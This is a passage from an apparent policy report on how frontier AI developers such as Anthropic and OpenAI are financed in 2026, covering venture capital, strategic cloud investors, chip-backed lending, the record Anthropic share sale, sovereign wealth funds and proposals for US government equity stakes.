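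Few private investors could do that for one company, but a large state could. It could also make a binding promise to fund future rounds. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain that an investor who does this gives up the right to stop, which is most valuable in the most innovative projects, where nobody knows what the tests will show. A state that removed financing risk entirely would therefore also remove the staging.

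The venture capital model describes companies without enough income to support themselves, so it fits Anthropic less well than it did a few years ago, now that customers pay most of the company's bills. Anthropic's compute commitments make the model fit better, because the payments fall due even when investors are unwilling to provide more money. The commitments also weaken staging, because an investor can decline the next round after a disappointing AI model, but the developer still owes most of the money for its compute.

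Venture markets do go bad. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 now sell at a discount of 59.1%, according to Dina (2026) in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf see more benefit in booms than most people do. They argue that when money is plentiful, investors can fund stranger ideas, so more of their companies fail but the successes are larger. In earlier work on actual start-ups, they found that companies funded in boom years were more likely to fail, but that those that succeeded were worth more and obtained more patents. A very new technology may need a boom to get through its early years.

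### The clean-technology bust

Venture capital has already tried to finance an industry with heavy equipment and long development times. Between 2006 and 2011, American venture firms put over $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups and lost more than half of it. Gaddy and colleagues investigated why, using public data to compare clean-energy companies that raised a Series A round in those years with software and medical companies of the same age. More than 90% of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 failed to return the money their Series A investors had put in.

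Returns varied widely by type of company. Companies that developed new materials, chemicals or processes returned about a sixth of the investment, and those that combined existing hardware in new ways returned 5%. Clean-energy software companies returned about three and a half times the investment, so energy itself can't have been the problem, although the financial crisis, falling gas prices and cheap Chinese solar panels made the losses worse.

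Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons the science-based companies suited venture capital badly. The companies took longer than the three to five years investors like to wait. They needed factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars while the technology was still in development. They sold commodities such as fuel and electricity, where margins are thin. And the large energy companies that might have bought them mostly didn't want to.

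The figures have some weaknesses. Ownership stakes were rarely public, so the researchers assumed 12% for every Series A investor. They also counted a company as worthless if it went three years without an exit or new money. Google's purchase of the thermostat maker Nest by itself raises the annual return for companies funded in 2010 from minus 23% to plus 45%. The period also leaves out Tesla, whose Series A investors made about 26 times their money by its public offering in 2010. A 12% stake was worth $192 million that day, far less than the more than $600 million Series A investors lost on new materials and processes alone.

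Frontier AI shares only some of these handicaps. It needs huge sums before anyone knows how good the next model will be. But Anthropic found customers much faster than the clean-energy companies did, and its margin on serving them is far better than a biofuel producer's. This could change if models become a commodity. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* describes how Kimi K3, a powerful, cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, unsettled investors in OpenAI and Anthropic.

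Medical start-ups also need a lot of capital and years of research, yet they did better than clean-technology start-ups, which suggests that high costs alone did not ruin clean technology. Gaddy and colleagues think buyers made the difference. Drug companies often buy a start-up after a successful trial, long before its product reaches the market. About 6% of medical start-ups were bought this way, while fewer than 4% of clean-energy companies sold on good terms. That small gap could matter a good deal because venture firms depend on one or two winners in twenty. Large technology companies have been far keener on AI than oil companies were on solar power, which makes a repeat of the bust less likely. But an AI bust would be bigger, since Anthropic's $65 billion round alone is more than twice what venture firms put into clean energy in six years.

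### Strength or strain?

The funding rounds said to be too large for venture capital have all found investors. Axios, using data from the research firm PitchBook, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of all venture dollars committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), using figures from the data company CB Insights, reports that worldwide venture investment reached a record $698.3 billion in the first three quarters, twice as much as a year earlier. That total includes $132 billion for OpenAI and $95 billion for Anthropic.

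Early investors have done very well, at least on paper. Anyone who bought into a developer at a valuation of $4 billion and held on until $1 trillion would have 250 times the original stake before dilution, enough to return almost any fund many times over. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day of trading. In early 2025, an Axios columnist suggested that cheap Chinese models could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had gone all in on frontier AI. That has not happened, and he now admits that the developers' revenues have grown enormously since.

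It is also not clear that the two giants have deprived other companies of funding. Without them, the worldwide total is still about $470 billion, well above the roughly $350 billion that the whole market attracted a year before. American rounds from seed to Series E, which exclude the very latest stages, raised $187.25 billion in the first three quarters. Help Net Security notes that this is slightly more than in the same period of 2021.

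However, the money reaches fewer companies. Those American rounds were spread over about 4,700 deals, little more than half the number in 2021, and the number of deals worldwide fell by 18.1% in a year. AI's share of venture money rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 53% in 2025 and 77% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, cited in Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku*. Kommersant reports that the median deal grew only slightly, from $3 million in 2025 to $3.4 million, while the average more than doubled to $49.8 million.

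These totals differ between trackers. For the third quarter of 2026, Crunchbase counted $159 billion (cited in National Law Review), KPMG $170.9 billion (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026) and CB Insights $187.2 billion. More importantly, the trackers count a whole round as venture investment even when other kinds of investor supply part of it. Anthropic's $95 billion, for example, includes money from the state-backed firm MGX. Totals of "venture dollars" are therefore a poor guide to how much venture funds themselves invested in start-ups.

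The funds that did take part also had less to do. Axios describes the promise to limited partners as "access" rather than "picking", because everybody knows which developers they want to own and the skill lies in getting the shares. A $1 billion cheque buys 0.1% of a company worth $1 trillion, compared with the 12% that Gaddy and colleagues assumed for a Series A investor, and a 0.1% stake doesn't normally come with a board seat. Private money is plentiful, but it has lost most of the selection and oversight that made it venture capital.

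Exits remain the least certain part. Only 18 companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, according to National Law Review, and several well-known companies put their plans to list on hold. Axios reported over the summer that shares in SpaceX, which also develops AI, had fallen 15% below their offer price. Limited partners have accepted unusual concentration because they expect a few enormous payouts after years of small ones. If those payouts are good but not enormous, limited partners may have less to invest in the next generation of funds, including those that back small companies with no connection to AI.

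Governments outside North America start with much less venture investment in AI. By the UN agency's count, North America attracted about $213 billion of the $270 billion that venture investors put into AI in 2025, or 79%, and its share had risen to 86% by the middle of 2026. The French developer Mistral raised $3.5 billion in Europe's largest round of the third quarter, while OpenAI raised nearly 38 times as much in nine months.

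## Companies, lenders and stock markets as the private alternative

Venture funds supplied at most a tenth of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in its March 2026 funding round. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the cloud company Amazon committed $50 billion, the chip maker Nvidia $30 billion and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion, which leaves $12 billion for all other investors. A government replacing this money would mainly be taking the place of those three companies.

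### Who pays for the frontier

Amazon and Nvidia are strategic investors, which means they invest partly to help their own businesses. Amazon rents out computers and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit from OpenAI's growth even if their shares in it never rise in value.

OpenAI's next round had a different group of investors. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* lists Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price among the investors that paid the first $11 billion in November. SoftBank and a group from the United Arab Emirates also joined, as did the venture firms Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz. T. Rowe Price is a large asset manager that mostly buys listed shares. Bankers call such firms crossover investors when they buy into a company before it goes public.

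By October 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Together that would be 29% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised. Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г* reports that Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans in late 2025 to invest up to $15 billion more, after Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

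Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion early in 2026, including $3 billion from Humain, a Saudi AI company. Nairametrics expected Humain's stake to turn into shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, after xAI and SpaceX merged. Google and Meta don't need outside shareholders to fund their own models as long as their other businesses cover the cost, though Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion in October.

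Sharma and O'Connor, who run the venture capital business at the investment bank William Blair, describe how these investors' motives differ. Strategic investors care about the effect on their main business. State funds can wait longer for a return and have national aims as well as financial ones. Infrastructure investors, who pay for data centres and power plants, count on demand for AI as a whole, so they don't have to guess which model will win. They are still exposed if that demand disappoints.

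Sharma and O’Connor also observe that traditional venture firms, faced with high valuations and rounds that are hard to get into, are looking at much younger companies. Selecting companies still takes skill at that stage.

### Money that comes back

The money in a strategic investment often returns to the investor as revenue. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, and the developer spends it on renting the cloud company's machines. The cloud company gets its cash back, reports $10 billion of revenue and keeps the shares, so the developer has in effect paid for computing power with shares. If providing that computing power cost the cloud company $6 billion, the shares really cost it $6 billion.

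It is not necessarily wrong for a cloud company to invest in an AI developer that spends the money on the cloud company's services. Suppliers have long lent money to customers who could not otherwise afford their products. But the cloud company has partly paid for its own sales, so its revenue overstates how much outside customers want AI. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses a large customer and the value of its shares in the developer at the same time, and is left with the data centres.

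The table shows the main flows between Anthropic and its two largest backers. The investment figures date from October and leave out what Google paid in the November private placement.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested in Anthropic | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
| Promised in addition | Up to $15 billion, with conditions | $20 billion, if Anthropic meets performance targets |
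| Anthropic's minimum spending on the company's cloud | $110 billion to 2036 | $114.5 billion to 2033 |
| Stake after the November share sale | 14.7% | 13.7% |

Amazon's investment in Anthropic, past and promised, would cover at most 30% of Anthropic's contract with Amazon. For Google the figure is 38%. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors, so the arrangement is only partly "circular".

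Customers' money also passes through the cloud companies. A business can buy Claude through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) cites a Reuters calculation that the fees came to about 16 cents per dollar of such sales in 2025. Anthropic also spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing power in the first half of 2026, some of it rented from Amazon.

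The investors also report higher profits when their stakes rise in value. Amazon reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and $12.3 billion of that reflected the higher price other investors had paid in Anthropic's latest round. Amazon had not sold those shares, so a fall in Anthropic's valuation would reverse the gains just as quickly.

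The best test of a circular arrangement is whether customers outside the circle eventually pay for it. Anthropic passes fairly well, since its business brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. OpenAI is much further from passing. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

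Strategic investors do some of venture capital's other jobs. Google releases its remaining $20 billion only if Anthropic meets its targets, which resembles staging. By contrast, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an Amazon credit facility that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon meets its own milestones for delivering compute, whether or not Anthropic's research is going well.

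Anthropic's strategic partners have little formal say in how the company is run. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that they mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes on ordinary matters. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. The partners' influence comes from their contracts, because they provide the machines and bring in almost half of Anthropic's revenue. They also compete with Anthropic, which raises antitrust concerns.

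### Borrowing against chips

Lenders have become as important as shareholders. In a typical deal, a new company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to a developer, whose rent repays the loan. The chips and the lease secure the loan. Because the new company owes the debt, the developer reports a lease instead of a loan.

Anthropic's first large deal of this kind, called Big Sky, raised $35 billion to buy Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which also supplies the chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which had to piece the deal together from four other companies' filings. In October, Broadcom announced a second deal worth $63 billion. Earlier that month, Bloomberg reported that banks and the investment firm Blackstone were preparing a $60 billion package, which may be the same deal. The two deals total $98 billion, about 50% more than Anthropic's record $65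 billion funding round.

An example shows who loses money when chips lose value quickly. The new company borrows $80 million from senior lenders and $20 million from junior lenders, who charge more interest because they are repaid last. It spends the $100 million on chips and rents them to the developer for five years, using the rent to repay $16 million of the senior loan each year. After two years the developer goes bankrupt, and the company still owes $48 million to the senior lenders and $20 million to the junior ones.

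If the chips are still worth $70 million, everyone gets their money back. But if a better generation of chips has cut their value to $30 million, the senior lenders lose $18 million and the junior lenders lose everything. If a third company has guaranteed the senior loan, that company pays the $18 million.

A fall in the chips' value doesn't hurt the lenders while the developer keeps paying rent. The developer bears the loss, because it still owes the old rent when newer chips would do the same work for less. If the lease ends before the rent has repaid the whole loan, the lenders are exposed to the chips' value again. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before Big Sky closed, reported that Broadcom would support the value of the chips for the senior lenders, which would pass this risk to Broadcom.

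The danger for lenders is a general slump in demand for AI. Developers would struggle to pay their rent, and lenders trying to sell the used chips would find other developers short of money too. Broadcom would have to honour its guarantees while its own sales were falling. Buildings are safer collateral than chips, because a data centre with a good power connection can house several generations of chips. Anthropic's lease on a site in Kentucky runs for 20 years.

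Broadcom is doing what a government does when it guarantees a loan. If a state offered such guarantees to established developers, it would replace a chip supplier that already has a strong commercial reason to provide them.

Anthropic can also borrow in its own name. It has a $15 billion credit line from a group of banks and can draw up to $77 billion by issuing convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google. OpenAI more often buys chips and servers itself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so it must raise more of the money upfront.

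### Stargate

President Trump announced OpenAI's Stargate programme at the White House in January 2025. He offered help with electricity supply, but the announcement included no federal money for construction. If the data centres end up being worth less than they cost, OpenAI, its partners and their lenders will take the first losses.

Stargate is largely privately financed, but one of its partners is Abu Dhabi's MGX. The project therefore includes some public money, though none from the United States.

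### Two share sales and a postponement

SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including the additional shares the banks bought under their option. The shares were offered at $135 and closed 19% higher on the first day. They fell well below $135 over the summer but had recovered to about $147 by late September. The sale gave xAI access to the stock market through SpaceX, its parent, although SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses compete for the same money.

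Anthropic followed on 19 November, becoming the first listed company whose main business is frontier AI. It priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested, after investors ordered almost seven times as many shares as were available. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* puts the basic sale at $81.3 billion. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement at the same price.

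The banks then used their own option, which brought the public sale to $93.5 billion and the total to $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The founders received about $2 billion of this for shares they sold, and the rest, before fees, went to the company. The seven buyers in the placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power. More than a fifth of the money in the largest share sale in history therefore came from the AI supply chain.

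OpenAI decided to wait to list on the stock market and now expects to do so in 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported in September that investors were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. By late November it had raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, close to what investors had offered. If it used up cash at the rate of its reported third-quarter operating losses, $15 billion would last about four months.

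### Has the stock market solved the problem?

People who think private capital is enough can cite Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, when it raised more in a single share sale than any company before it. It did so in a bad month for technology shares. The Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). A stock market listing also makes it easier for venture funds to sell their stakes, which is the hardest part of investing in a company this large. Early investors now have a market price and can sell once their lock-up agreements end.

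Anthropic received about $118 billion and already held $131 billion. The total of $249 billion would cover only 55% of the payments due before the end of 2030. Revenue will cover much of the rest if it keeps growing, and Anthropic can sell more shares, but it can't know today at what price.

Anthropic's share price has already moved a lot. ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026) records a high of $115.10 and a close of $97.17 on the first day. Within about a week the shares were trading at roughly $82, just under the offer price, and on 1 December they were above $110. EconoTimes notes that the recovery came around the time Anthropic joined some large share indexes. Funds that track an index must buy the shares in it, so part of the rise may have had little to do with the company's prospects.

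A lower share price makes Anthropic's next share sale more expensive, though the company keeps the money it has already raised. To raise $50 billion at $110 a share, it would have to issue about 455 million shares. At $82 it would need to issue 610 million, a third more. Estimates of the company's value also differ widely. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, mentions that the research firm New Constructs thought the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of what buyers paid.

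Both financing risk and weak revenue could explain OpenAI's difficulties. The market turned against AI while the company was raising money, but its annualized revenue was also stuck at about $50 billion from September to November, nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes. Investors therefore had reason to offer less even without the market downturn.

The fall in Nvidia's shares is just as hard to interpret. Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's $600 billion crisis* reports that Nvidia lost more than 30% of its value between its October record and 12 November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal. Doubts about AI spending and its financing also contributed to the fall. Investors did not abandon AI companies altogether. On the day of the resignation, Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026) reported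 sharp falls at CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, but small gains at Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom.

Nvidia's troubles matter to other AI companies because it funds so many of them. It promised $30 billion to OpenAI, bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in the placement and has financed many of the smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. It pays in cash, so a low share price doesn't stop it from investing, but worried shareholders or a new chief executive might. Sharma and O'Connor point to similar pressure in private credit, where investors have been asking funds for their money back. Frontier AI has many kinds of investor, but a loss of confidence could affect most of them at once.

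A new developer without revenue can raise very little from companies, lenders or stock markets, so it has to rely on venture capital and wealthy individuals. Anthropic, by comparison, reported $33.2 billion of revenue for the nine months before it listed. Lenders that finance chips want a tenant who can pay rent for five years, or a guarantor like Broadcom. Amazon and Google have less reason to back a newcomer that competes with their own models and their largest investments.

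Famous founders can still raise a good deal that way. Safe Superintelligence, started in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. Anthropic started with hundreds of millions of dollars and no revenue. But $3 billion would have paid for only about three months of Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026. For an entrant on this scale, a government guarantee or a large advance order could determine whether it can borrow, because it would give lenders the dependable tenant they want.

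## The state as shareholder

A government can acquire part of a company without giving it any new money. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a billion shares. If a state fund pays $10 billion for 100 million new shares, the developer can buy $10 billion more compute. If the state already owed the developer a $10 billion grant and now requires 100 million new shares in return, the developer gets only the money it was expecting, and its existing shareholders own less of it. If the developer gives the state 100 million new shares for nothing, about $9 billion of wealth moves from the other shareholders to the public, and the compute budget stays the same. The state ends up with about 9% of the company in all three cases, but only the cash purchase pays for additional training.

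### Cash from sovereign wealth funds

States buy shares in frontier developers for cash mainly through sovereign wealth funds, or state-owned investment funds. The Gulf funds get their money largely from oil and gas, and Singapore's from past budget surpluses and investment returns. The government sets a fund's mandate (what it may buy, how much risk it may take, and whether it should also serve national aims), and professional staff choose the investments.

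Sovereign wealth funds don't have to return money to limited partners after ten years, as venture funds usually do. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, judges its performance mainly by its return over 20 years. But a fund's mandate can rule out investing in frontier developers. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, generally can't buy into a private company until it is about to list.

The table shows some of the rounds that state-backed investors have joined. It gives the total size of each round, because developers rarely publish what each investor paid.

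| Investor | Country | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | OpenAI, $6.6 billion (2024); xAI, $6 billion (2024) and $20 billion (2026); Anthropic, $30 billion and $65 billion (2026) |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | xAI, $6 billion (2024) and $20 billion (2026); Anthropic, $13 billion (2025) and $30 billion (2026) |
| Humain, which the Public Investment Fund owns | Saudi Arabia | xAI, $20 billion (2026) |
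| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic, $13 billion (2025) and $30 billion (2026) |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic, $30 billion (2026) |

Humain's $3 billion made up 15% of xAI's round. GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round with the investment firm Coatue, but the Financial Times reported beforehand that each planned to invest only $1.5 billion, or 5% of the total.

State funds also buy shares from other investors, which gives the developer no money. In 2024 a company linked to Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money went to FTX's creditors, and the shares carried no votes. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Now that Anthropic is listed, any government can buy its shares on the stock exchange, but the money would go to the seller.

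Dario Amodei later came to support raising money in the Gulf. In a message to Anthropic's staff that WIRED published in July 2025, he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He also worried that a potential investor in the next round has some influence even without votes. That seems right, and this influence matters more for a developer short of cash than for Anthropic today.

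Gulf states have also wanted computing capacity at home. Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia a few months before Humain invested in xAI. OpenAI is developing a large site in Abu Dhabi with G42, an AI company that helped found MGX. Deals like these may be worth more to the host government than shareholder voting rights.

Sovereign funds do the first of venture capital's five jobs well. They can also stage their investment by turning down later rounds, and can exit through a stock market listing. However, their small stakes give them little oversight. They are also less useful for selection, because they have mostly joined large rounds in companies that other investors had already backed, so a new laboratory with no revenue would still need someone else to invest first.

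A country without oil or large reserves can't easily copy them. President Trump signed an order in 2025 that seeks to establish an American sovereign wealth fund. The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) points out that the federal government is $39 trillion in debt. The government would in effect be borrowing to buy shares, which pays only if the shares earn more than the interest.

### Intel: shares for a grant

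The US government bought its stake in Intel with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to the company. The Biden administration had promised Intel nearly $8 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises US chip factories, and had paid $2.2 billion of it. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the Commerce Department agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion early. The other $3.2 billion for the stake came from Secure Enclave, a programme under which Intel makes secure chips for the Defense Department.

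In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47 each. Its shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the stake was worth about $10.7 billion. Intel issued 274.6 million shares at once and put the other 158.7 million into escrow until the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If the programme ends before Intel has received all the money, the government gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for nothing and Intel cancels the rest. About a third of the stake was still in escrow in July 2026, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), so the stake's headline value included shares the government didn't yet have.

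The deal gave Intel its money sooner and with fewer conditions. Intel reported on 27 August 2025 that it had received the whole $5.7 billion. The Commerce Department also dropped the construction milestones Intel would have had to meet, most of the workforce rules, and its right to a share of the cash if the factories did unusually well. James Tierney, a law professor, writes in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025) that the government turned conditional grants into unconditional, permanent capital. That is slightly too strong, because Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and it still faces limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries.

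Whether the deal added to Intel's funding depends on what would have happened without it. It added nothing to the original award. But Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that Intel had delayed its Ohio factory and may have been unable to keep its promises, in which case the government could have tried to reclaim the money. If Intel would otherwise have lost the $5.7 billion, the deal effectively supplied it. Intel had certified that it had already spent at least $7.9 billion on eligible costs, which makes a total loss less likely. The terms of the original award are not fully public, so outsiders can't settle the question.

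Intel listed some disadvantages of the government's stake for its other shareholders. Unlike a grant, the new shares diluted their holdings. Intel also warned that other governments might want shares in exchange for their grants. And 76% of its revenue came from outside the United States, where a large American government stake could subject it to additional rules.

The deal did very little of what venture capital does. Officials had already selected Intel for a subsidy in 2024. The new agreement ended staged payments for the $5.7 billion and kept them only for Secure Enclave. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote as Intel's board recommends, except where a vote would damage Intel's relationship with the government or its duties under the deal. Most venture investors would want much more control and information in return for funding a tenth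 of a company.

The agreement does give the government influence over whether Intel keeps majority ownership of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for other companies. If Intel gives up that majority, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. When the government's stake was worth $41 billion, Intel's shares traded at about $95, so this right would have been worth about $18 billion. Intel's other shareholders would bear that cost, so selling the factories would be expensive for them even if the sale were otherwise good for the company.

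A government could treat a frontier developer the same way, by asking for shares in return for a grant or free compute that the government had already promised. The developer might get its compute sooner, but it wouldn't get more than it had been promised.

### The American portfolio

The US portfolio has grown quickly since the Intel deal. In February 2026, CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* counted about $10 billion committed, most of it to Intel. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the stakes, listed 31 deals in August, and by early December it counted 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. An earlier edition of the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted $26.5 billion across 29 deals, sixteen of which involved the Commerce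 Department.

The word "stake" covers very different bargains, as a few of the deals that CBS News and Lawfare describe show.

| Company | What the government gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion it had already awarded | 9.9% of the shares and the foundry warrant |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | $400 million, a minimum price and orders for magnets | Stock and warrants that could make up 15% of the company |
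| Trilogy Metals | $35.6 million | 10% of the shares |
| Lithium Americas | Later repayment of a loan | Warrants for 5% of the company |
| U.S. Steel | Permission for a Japanese takeover | A "golden share", which carries a veto over some decisions |

The U.S. government got more control over U.S. Steel without paying than it got over Intel for $8.9 billion. For MP Materials, the minimum price and guaranteed orders may matter as much as the government's shares, because they give the company income to borrow against.

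The administration has now turned to Nvidia. On 23 November its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after he left, and the next day Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company. According to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026), Trump had not yet raised the idea with Nvidia. In early December, White House officials told Semafor that people should take the suggestion seriously, and Nvidia's shares rose nearly 5%, as NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'* reported. Shareholders don't normally welcome dilution, so some may have been hoping for favours from the government. Dan Primack of Axios writes in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (2026) that none of this would be free-market capitalism, but that it is rather late to object on those grounds.

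Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in one quarter this year and has little need for public money. The government already collects a share of the proceeds from some of Nvidia's chip sales to China, an estimated 15–20% according to Mint. A government stake would therefore be a way to share in Nvidia's profits or influence its decisions. It might help frontier developers indirectly, because Nvidia invests in them, but Nvidia could make those investments without a new shareholder.

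### OpenAI's 5% and Anthropic's own fund

In June 2026, Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the US government might take stakes, and spoke of giving "pieces" of them to the public. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out. The following month, the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested that each leading AI company contribute 5% of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*).

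At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, about twice what the US government has invested in its entire portfolio. Giving the government that stake would bring OpenAI no cash, whether the company issued new shares or existing owners gave up some of theirs. OpenAI might gain goodwill in Washington, but it would still need money to pay Oracle and Nvidia.

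The public would also have to wait for its money. Young AI companies tend to reinvest what they earn, so unless OpenAI began to pay dividends, the fund could pay people only by selling shares. If the fund were worth $62.5 billion and paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get about $9 a year.

Anthropic has chosen a private version. According to The National, it is committing 5% of its shares, subject to shareholder approval, to a Public Benefit Fund that can give to charities or directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic rather than an elected government decides who benefits. Like OpenAI's proposal, the fund distributes wealth but raises no capital.

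### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would require any company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue to pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, in the same mix of share classes it already has. The tax would cover developers of large models, makers of AI chips, operators of AI data centres and producers of advanced robots.

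Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would start with $7 trillion of shares. It would aim to pay out 5% a year, or about $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per American. The money could also go to health care, education and housing.

The source of this cash is unclear. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares, so companies would have to pay large dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same amount, bringing total dividends to $700 billion a year, close to the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. Companies could not spend the money they paid in dividends on chips. The fund's managers could choose to sell shares instead, but that would reduce the public's stake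 below half.

The bill would also make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Whenever a company issued new shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the government. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half owned by the government, sells $50 billion of new shares to investors. The company is now worth $1.05 trillion and the government must again own half, so its stake grows from $500 billion to $525 billion although it has paid nothing. The company keeps all the cash, but the earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $500 billion to $475 billion. Borrowing would avoid this, so developers would probably borrow more.

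Venture funds would have another reason for caution. A start-up would owe nothing until its AI revenue passed $200 million a year, but the companies that pass that mark are the rare winners whose returns cover a fund's losses on its failures. In the earlier example of a $100 million fund, halving the value of the one big winner would cut the fund's total return from $345 million to $195 million.

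The bill might force strategic investors to sell their stakes. It would give companies 90 days to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses, and it would bar firms with any other kind of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, this could force Amazon, which has a large retail business, to give up its stake in Anthropic. Congress or the courts might interpret "held" more narrowly, to mean "controlled". Otherwise, the bill would remove some of the largest sources of private money without providing any funding itself.

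Sanders, however, wants the public to be able to slow AI down and share in its earnings, not to finance it. A seven-person commission would vote the government's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allow. The directors would pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. This oversight would be far stronger than what venture investors have over OpenAI or Anthropic today, though it would serve different ends. The bill uses a revenue threshold instead of selecting companies individually, and it has no staged funding because the government provides no money that it could withhold. It also bans the fund from rescuing a failing AI company.

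The bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in the November elections, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it and get it past a presidential veto.

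### Do taxpayers gain?

The best argument for public ownership is that taxpayers who share a company's risks should also share its profits. If Intel had received the $8.9 billion as a grant, private shareholders would have received all the gains from the rise in its share price. Instead, the government held a stake that was recently worth about $41 billion. That alone is more than the roughly $30 billion it has put into its whole portfolio.

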